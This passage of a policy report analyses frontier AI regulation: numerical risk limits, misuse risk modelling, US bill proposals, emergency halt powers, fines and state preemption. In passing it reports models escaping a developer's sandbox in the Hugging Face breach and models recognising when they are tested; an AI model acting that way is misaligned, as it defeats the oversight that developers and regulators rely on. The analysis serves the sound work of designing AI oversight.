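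A statute that punished any developer whose risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 would therefore give a numerical limit more legal force than it has in these industries. It would also apply the limit to deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers of frontier AI and a kind of danger that these industries mostly leave out of their numerical targets. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and it requires specific design features instead. The closest precedents therefore favour required safeguards over a numerical limit.

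### A 10% estimate and a limit of 1 in 5,000

Hubinger personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which far exceeds all of these limits. Even a 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05% a year, which is about 50 times the British limit of 0.02% a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people.

The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Hubinger's covers the whole industry while the British limit covers one site. If ten companies contributed equally to the risk, each would account for about 0.1% a year, five times the limit. Britain also tolerates more risk from all its industrial sites together than from any one of them. A hundred sites exactly at the limit would produce one such accident every 50 years on average.

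Engineers can estimate a chemical plant's risk partly from the failure rates of its valves and tanks, whereas Hubinger's figure is a judgement about something unprecedented. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even a burst dam or a crowd crush. The yearly average of 1.05% may also mislead, because Hubinger worries mainly about future systems and might put this year's risk far lower and a later year's far higher.

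The comparison is too lenient on AI because an AI catastrophe could kill far more people. HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 500 people should be ten times rarer than one that kills 50. By that rule, a pandemic that killed 5 million people would be intolerable above 1 in 500 million a year. Nobody designed the criterion for events of that size, but a limit set for 50 deaths is clearly too lenient for extinction.

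HSE's limit for individuals is a better match. Extinction kills everyone, so its probability is also each person's chance of dying from it, however many companies contribute to the risk. At 1.05% a year, that chance is about 100 times HSE's limit for members of the public. Even if Hubinger's estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still be roughly at the limit.

A numerical limit must also specify a period and account for the number of developers. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month would let one company run a risk of about 11% in a year. If five companies each stayed at that ceiling and their risks were independent, the chance of extinction within a year would be about 45%.

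### From test results to probabilities

To estimate the risk from misuse, researchers start with a threat scenario, such as criminals using a model to break into mid-sized companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each success. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly harm. Researchers calculate this for a world with little or no AI and for a world with the model, and the difference is the expected harm the model adds.

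Suppose 100 groups each launch ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model lets each group launch 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm becomes $240 million, so the model adds $140 million.

A test score doesn't supply the new figures directly. It might show that a model can solve a certain coding problem, but criminals need much more than that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore proposes asking experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop a given type of malware, if a particular task is the hardest the model can solve more than nine times out of ten. In the cybersecurity study, nine experts gave ranges for their answers, and a computer simulation combined ranges of this kind into a distribution of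 possible harm. Language models also produced estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The calculation is careful, but the resulting number rests on a few people's judgements and may look more objective than it is.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied a similar approach to Claude Mythos Preview. Their main evidence was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model from before 2026 had completed it, but GPT-5.5 did in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculated that ordinary public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, the developer's restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

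Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative because they chose many of the inputs themselves. The $500 billion starting figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that change alone would put the result between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The calculation also ignores how AI helps defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, or to about $6 billion if the starting figure were also $100 billion.

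Even $6 billion is a lot of damage, but most of the total comes from many small losses. It is a poor guide to the chance of a single attack that does more than $1 billion of damage, the American state laws' threshold for a catastrophe. A regulator therefore couldn't use the result to decide whether a model exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any figure. An attacker must succeed at every one of several stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance at each of two laboratory stages. The overall chance is 1 in 20,000. A model that made the planning perfect would only double it, to 1 in 10,000. If the model also raised the chance at each laboratory stage to 5%, the overall chance would be 1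 in 400. Existing tests mostly measure planning and some laboratory knowledge. Researchers have no agreed tests for the later stages, where a small change could matter most.

Testers can't avoid these problems by counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 30,000 uses without one. They would also have to be sure that the model behaved the same way outside the test, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

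### Absolute risk or added risk

A limit could apply to a model's absolute risk or only to its marginal risk, which some developers already measure as the risk a model adds to a baseline such as rivals' models. If the sample limit of 1 in 10,000 applied only to marginal risk, the developer could lawfully go ahead with the 2% release by showing that existing models already created nearly all of that risk.

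If withholding a model would leave the public just as exposed to risk, there is a good argument for allowing its release, because a ban would give up the model's benefits without making anyone safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar principle in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one, while a new AI model usually adds to those already available. Passengers have also had decades to judge the safety of existing trains.

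The main argument against basing the limit on added risk is that the baseline can drift. If each release may add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, five releases can raise it from zero to 2.5% without breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to slowly boiling a frog. It also finds that developers' results are hard to compare because they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date prevents drift, but it doesn't help to choose the limit.

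A different weakness of absolute risk limits is that withdrawing only one of several equally dangerous models achieves almost nothing. A legislature would therefore have to apply the limits to every major developer at about the same time, including those with models already on sale. It would also need to monitor the combined risk from all models, since ten models with independent risks of 1 in 10,000 a year together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

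### Who should choose the limit

Developers now mostly decide for themselves how much risk to allow, often without stating a limit. Stelling and colleagues point out that if a company names no acceptable level of risk, it still sets one implicitly when it decides its safeguards are sufficient. An explicit level would let outsiders notice if the company later relaxed it.

Developers' best argument for choosing the acceptable level of risk is that they understand the technology. That qualifies them to help estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. The NRC's history describes setting safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. Politicians also had a part in the British limit of 1 in 5,000, which came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports,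 and ministers judged that the risk would be just tolerable after improvements.

Political decisions about risk don't always match the measured risk. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, and Britain then introduced licences for some outdoor activity centres, although the historic risk of death was low. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats this as a legitimate response to public concern about children's safety, but an AI developer might fear a similarly strict response to a frightening but minor incident. A legislature could make that less likely by consulting the public and setting the risk limit before such an incident, then leaving independent evaluators to estimate whether each model meets it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites proposals for panels of people from different affected groups.

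The NRC took seven years to settle its safety goals, from its advisers' recommendation in 1979 to the final policy in 1986. That included a two-year trial in which it did not use the goals in licensing. AI may change too quickly for a seven-year process, but regulators could run a similar trial while other rules are in force.

### Safeguards until measurement improves

The uncertainty in these estimates is the main reason to begin with required safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger protections if a model completes the whole simulated network attack even once in a fixed set of trials. Their case for this rule doesn't depend on the $67.9 billion figure, because the move from no completed attacks to some is a clear change in what models can do. Following *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), they would use estimates of harm to help decide where to set such triggers,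 but not to decide whether each model can be released.

The rule would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike. In practice, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under that policy, even though the model completed the attack three times as often as GPT-5.5.

Test results depend heavily on how the test is run. Giving a model ten times as much text to work through improved its performance by up to 59%, and researchers saw no sign of a plateau. A model that fails within the official text limit might therefore succeed for an attacker who sets a higher one. Running only a few trials also leaves wide uncertainty, since two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A law would have to specify the text limit, the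 software around the model and the number of trials, and let a regulator update them.

Rules on safeguards are also not directly tied to harm. The same ability becomes more dangerous if more groups want to misuse it, and less dangerous if victims improve their defences, but the trigger for the safeguards stays the same. A developer that passes the 500-hour test in the sample sentence might have cut its 2% risk to 0.001%, or only to 1.9%. A list of dangerous abilities also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of, or one that depends more on how people use a model than on its test scores.

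A legislature could recover some of what these rules lose by combining them with a safety case and a published target for risk. The required safeguards would cover the dangers that testers can already measure, and the developer would have to justify the remaining risk to the regulator. The target would help officials judge whether the safeguards were strict enough. If it were 1 in 10,000, the developer that estimated a 2% risk from its release would have to justify a risk 200 times the target. The regulator could refuse the release without having to prove that 2% was the right figure.

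## Inspection, the power to stop a model, and penalties

A risk limit or a list of safeguards restrains developers only if someone can check whether they comply, stop a model that falls short, and impose penalties that leave a developer worse off for breaking the rule than for following it. Members of Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed ways of doing this in the United States, but as of December 5, 2026, none of the proposals is law. Most would give the leading role to the Commerce Department. The proposals differ on who would test models, who could halt one, and whether states could require more.

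### Six proposals

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a regulatory floor. Models would have to meet government safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, could also make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people in charge of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The draft's main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill were signed in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028.

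Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring approval before any advanced model is released. How strict the system is would depend on the test the regulator applied. Schiff bases his case on competition. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he said in October that profit and "a collective action problem" made voluntary safeguards insufficient.

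On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a third bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as the state laws do, and would add outside assessments and emergency orders. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

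Two developers have made their own proposals for federal law. Anthropic quietly circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. The company confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2. Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, analyses the blueprint provision by provision.

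| Proposal | Safety standard or process | Internal use | Who tests | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Binding standards from the government | Covered; tests come before internal deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Binding approval before release | The licence applies to release | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Survive |
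| FRONTIER Act, July | Process, with an assessment of risks against benefits | Covered | Independent verifiers with a federal licence | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Lose force on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Process | Covered in the July text; Trahan had not released the revised text by November 29 | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models | Survive |
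| Anthropic's draft | Process | Partly; a court can halt use as well as release | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Lose force if they target frontier AI |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Process | Companies track self-improving AI; the official test comes before release | CAISI, plus private auditors | None | Lose force on the same risks |

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump has repeatedly rejected AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation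 In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### Which companies and activities a law would reach

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers of requirements. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents. A "large" developer must also have a framework and a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. A developer is large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must let outsiders judge whether its precautions are adequate.

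A company earning $500 million a year takes in $1.5 billion over three years, so it would stay out of the top tier however dangerous its models were. A company that sold nothing would miss both upper tiers even if it had spent $50 billion. Anthropic's June framework handles this better. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded developer even if it never released anything.

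The proposals also treat the unreleased model in the third test case differently. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test it before the developer could run thousands of copies internally. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could start running the copies immediately. The developer's verifier would have to report at least every six months on risks, including those from internal use, and officials could order an earlier assessment. Under the MONITOR Act or OpenAI's blueprint, the main official check comes before release, so a model that never left the company might never face it.

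The July bill would improve on California's incident reporting by requiring a report within 72 hours when a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have triggered this requirement.

### Who tests, and what they can see

Supporters of private verifiers argue that nobody yet knows how to test these models properly. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the Obernolte–Trahan approach, points out that testers can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. The science of testing has to develop quickly. Much of the best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which see only what developers agree to show them. A licence and a legal right of access would help these organisations, and several verifiers could try different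 methods at once.

A government tester can also use classified intelligence and official expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, which no private firm can match. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and more independent. But the government lacks guaranteed access to the models, the latest testing methods and enough people who understand them. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would build that capacity in the Energy Department and require the most powerful developers to submit models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for continuous testing by both government and independent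 experts, with audits before release.

The July FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed account of a private verifier's work. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. A very large developer must then give the verifier unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. The developer can impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier must describe any limits on what it saw.

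The verifier sends each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate away a bad finding before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate, and the developer must send the government a summary within 30 days of the original report. The verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

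The verifier judges whether the developer's level of protection is "acceptable", which the July bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Suppose that in the 2% release a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the release would pass if the verifier accepted an estimate of $30 billion in benefits. This test is stricter than one based only on the developer's profits, because it includes the harm to everyone. But it allows a large risk whenever the expected benefits are larger, and nobody can reliably measure those benefits before release.

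A failed assessment also has limited consequences. The bill lists fines for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or filing misleading reports, but none for failing the assessment or ignoring the recommended fixes. Unless the danger justified an emergency order, a developer could publish a report calling its precautions inadequate and carry on. The developer in the weakened policy case would face more scrutiny than under state law, because the verifier would have to report within seven days if it decided its earlier approval no longer held, but the developer still wouldn't have to restore the old promise. Officials could partly close this gap by using their power to set minimum requirements for frameworks, if courts read that power broadly.

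Anthropic's draft gives evaluators fewer obligations. They register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they can certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

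OpenAI's blueprint relies on yearly private audits of whether a developer follows its own framework, and on a CAISI evaluation before release. The developer would also write its own public report and decide what to leave out to protect its secrets. Khan recommends that a regulator receive a complete, confidential version so someone outside the company can check whether the omissions are justified.

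Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. No statute backs the deadline, so to press a company that missed it, the government would rely mainly on powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls.

### Who can stop a model, and on what evidence

The proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so government delay hurts the developer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI must evaluate a model but can't block it, and if CAISI misses its deadline the developer can go ahead. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both leave a release lawful until someone intervenes, but they differ on who that should be.

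Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin, who now works for the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm to the public if the model stays available.

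Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because a secret government letter in June forced it to withdraw two models. In August, five Democratic senators demanded answers about the administration's unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An official who can act alone to stop a model can use that power to punish a critic, favour a rival, or extract concessions unrelated to safety. A judge who hears both sides makes these abuses harder.

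Requiring a detailed case and a judge's decision would delay the order. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to build its own case. If that took a week and the judge took another, the model would stay available for about 17 days. The intrusion into Hugging Face took hours. If the developer had already published the weights, the order would come too late to matter.

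Courts can act faster than this, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders in urgent cases, sometimes before hearing the other side. But a judge must still apply the test in the law, and imminence is a poor test for some catastrophes. If the 2% release might help someone build a biological weapon, the attack could be a year away. The department would struggle to call the attack imminent on the day of release, and by the time it could, the attacker might no longer need the model.

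The July FRONTIER Act instead lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order without a finished technical assessment, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The developer can then ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make new written findings each time to renew it.

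The bill also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is defined as one that is foreseeable and material. Under this wording, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe could be far off. The Secretary could therefore argue that a 2% chance of catastrophe was enough, although a court might read "imminent" more narrowly. An order can cover training and internal use as well as release, and it normally extends to later models that the developer trains largely on the banned model's outputs.

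Several provisions guard against a repeat of what happened in June. The Secretary must tell Congress about every order within three days and publish final orders with reasons. The act would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could try to avoid that rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

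But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The Secretary is a political appointee and needs no one else's agreement. A 45-day halt to all sales would cost a company with $500 million in yearly revenue about $62 million, and one with $20 billion about $2.5 billion. The threat alone might make a company give in, even if a court would later overturn the order.

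A sensible compromise would let the department act first but make it go to a judge much sooner. Its order could take effect at once and lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. Ten days would be long enough to contain many emergencies, and a groundless order would cost the same two companies about $14 million and $550 million respectively. The judge's test should also cover serious risks that would become harder to control after release, even if the harm was not imminent.

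A legal power to halt a model works only if someone is able to shut the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is one of the less burdensome safeguards to require, but it works only on copies the developer controls, so it cannot stop copies run from public or stolen weights.

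### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue could release a model a month earlier by skipping a required test. Running the test would defer about $42 million in revenue ($500 million divided by 12). If the developer counts that as a loss, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals only 2.4% of what the developer gains by breaking the law.

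If every violation led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $42 million to deter the developer. If officials catch only one violation in four, the average cost to the developer is a quarter of the fine, so the fine must exceed about $167 million, a third of the company's yearly revenue. If better inspection let officials catch half of violations, about $83 million would be enough.

Revenue is a rough measure of what delay costs. Some customers would wait, older models would keep selling, and the company would avoid some expenses, so the real loss might be a tenth as large, or $4.2 million. If officials caught one violation in four, the fine would still have to exceed $17 million, and a $1 million fine would work only if a month's delay cost less than $250,000. But a developer that expected to fall behind its competitors might value a month at far more than its current sales.

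The July FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A 30-day violation would bring a fine of up to $30 million, which is still less than the $42 million gain. If one violation in four is caught, a violation would have to last 167 days before the expected fine matched the gain. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a month is worth $1.67 billion, so the violation would have to last more than 18 years.

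Under the bill, defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, or up to $300 million a month. That would deter the smaller company, but the larger one could pay it and still profit from defying the order. Anyone who willfully breaks an order, or directs others to do so, also faces up to ten years in prison, which executives would have to serve themselves even if the company could pay the fines.

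Fines based on turnover grow with the company, but the European Union's maximum of 3% equals only about 11 days of revenue. If a month's delay would lose a company a month's revenue, the fine for avoiding that delay would have to exceed 8.3% of yearly turnover to outweigh the gain, even if every violation were caught. If officials caught one violation in four, it would have to exceed 33%.

If a developer gained a month by skipping a test, suspending its model for a month would cancel that gain, whatever the company earns. If only one violation in four were caught, the suspension would have to last four months to offset the expected gain. A suspension would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, so a regulator might hesitate to use it for anything short of a serious breach.

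Very high penalties can also encourage concealment. A company that could be fined $167 million for a mistake has a strong reason not to report the mistake. The law should punish hiding a violation much more heavily than the violation itself, and reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own violation.

### State laws and later changes

Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, unless Congress renewed the override, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July bill narrowed the override to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and dropped the expiry date. Under that bill, New York could no longer impose stricter reporting duties, for example. The wording doesn't clearly rule out a state ban on releases above some level of risk, since such a ban falls under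 none of the three subjects, but a state could not make outside approval a condition of release.

Trahan's revision would replace this with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive and weaker ones are overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. That could be difficult if, for example, a state required incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 but covered fewer kinds of incident. Congress could avoid many such disputes by letting a developer comply with both laws whenever it can.

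The SAFE AI Act also leaves stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stressed that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Anthropic's draft would override frontier safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

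The industry argues for pre-emption on the grounds that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, of which states enacted 131 in 2025 by the group's count. Only three states have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and those laws are very similar, so overriding them would account for a small part of any such saving.

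Khan warns that Congress could override state laws with a single sentence, years before CAISI has the methods and staff to build a testing system that replaces them. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act is less dangerous because state laws would stay in force in the meantime. Congress could also let any override take effect only once the federal rules are in operation.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials must review their requirements for frameworks every year, after public consultation. They can raise the Act's thresholds for computing power and company size, but not lower them. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after two years, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about a ninth as many. Only Congress could then extend the law to cover the newer model.

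Anthropic's draft is even more rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set a standard for what counts as safe. This protects companies from sudden changes, and a regulator that can rewrite its rules is always open to lobbying by the best-informed companies. Khan suggests public consultation and written reasons for each change to guard against this lobbying. These steps are slow, so a statute would need a faster way to make urgent corrections, perhaps with an expiry date.

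### Supervising companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, rather than the model, the main object of regulation. An inspector would start with the developer's practices instead of a model's test results, examining how the company secures its weights, monitors its agents and decides that a model is ready, and who inside it can say no. A weakness found in one project would count against the company's other projects too.

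The Hugging Face breach shows why inspection could help. OpenAI was already testing the models for hacking ability when they escaped, so such tests would not have revealed the weakness in its sandbox. An inspector who knew how the company ran its experiments might have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed.

Some of the federal proposals already work partly in this way. The July FRONTIER Act sets its upper tiers by revenue and spending, and its verifiers assess a developer's governance and practices as well as its models. Before publishing his bill, Schiff called placing independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that legislation should make it compulsory for all AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

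Company-level supervision has two main weaknesses. It can miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and a standard such as "good governance" is easier to satisfy on paper than a test that a model either passes or fails. Bank supervisors deal with the second problem by examining how a bank is run while also enforcing a fixed capital ratio. An AI regulator could do the same by inspecting the whole company while also requiring specific safeguards for every model. To cover small developers, it would still need a test triggered by a model's abilities.

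### A regulator run by the industry

Another proposal is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and the members fund FINRA. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

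An AI version could hire specialists at salaries the civil service can't match, and could revise technical rules faster than Congress. A testing body like the one Hassabis proposed could work this way. It would also reduce the antitrust problem that hampers a voluntary slowdown, because developers would set common standards under a statute and government supervision. Unlike the White House accord, it would bind unwilling companies, provided the law made membership a condition of developing or releasing a frontier model.

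Advocacy groups that want the government to write the rules would probably object. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The FINRA model can partly meet this demand if the government agency sets the acceptable level of risk and the private body only works out how to test for it. If the body's members choose the level themselves, they will still decide how much danger the public has to accept.

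FINRA's power to stop a firm is also limited. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't have the final say over who may stay in business. An industry-run AI regulator would therefore need a government agency ready to confirm an urgent halt within days.

The biggest difference may be the number of members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget or the market. A body for frontier developers might have five or ten members, each paying a large share of its costs and employing many of the people qualified to work for it. Its inspectors would know that they might later work for a company they were about to fail.

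## The objection that minimum standards protect large companies

Some critics expect any minimum standard to favour large AI companies, whoever enforces it. An industry-run regulator would depend on the few companies it supervised, but even an independent one would impose fixed compliance costs, which weigh more on small firms. If an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. Large companies can also afford to help officials write the technical rules, and they will tend to recommend what they already do.

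Approval delays are also harder on newcomers. An established developer keeps selling its old model during a six-month review. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $120 million from investors to survive the same wait.

### Capture and rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a theory of regulatory capture in 1971. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries try to buy with money and political support. A few companies with a lot at stake lobby hard, while each voter has too little reason to study a draft rule. Companies usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because they would have to share subsidies with newcomers.

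One such barrier is a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms or products from new requirements. The EU's AI Act has a temporary one. It gives older models until August 2027 to comply, but a newcomer releasing its first model in 2026 had to comply immediately.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway freight journeys were short, and inferred that railways had obtained the limits to hold back a competitor. But the pattern could also reflect population density, since sparsely populated states have longer rail journeys and less reason to fear heavy trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed rather than showed that a rule that helps an industry must hurt the public.

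Sam Peltzman, who put the theory into mathematical form, takes a milder view. He says that even useful safety rules can reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). It is far easier for established drug companies than for small ones to bear the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many small American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010.

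*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a dominant company can gain from a rule that also costs it money, if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Suppose the company has 60% of sales, and a 1% rise in price leads customers to buy 1% less and small rivals to produce 2% more. By the paper's formula, a rule that adds $10 to the rivals' cost of each extra unit raises the price by about $4.44, so the dominant company gains if its own average cost rises by less than that.

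A yearly audit doesn't fit this example. It costs the same however much a company sells, so a rival that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, extend the theory to such costs, which mainly help a dominant company by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones.

### What economic models predict

Economists' findings on minimum quality standards depend heavily on their assumptions. In 1979, Hayne Leland assumed that buyers can't judge quality, so they pay a price that reflects the average and sellers of better goods may leave the market. A minimum standard can help by removing the worst sellers, but Leland found that an industry allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a standard may or may not help and concluded that hidden quality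 alone doesn't justify one.

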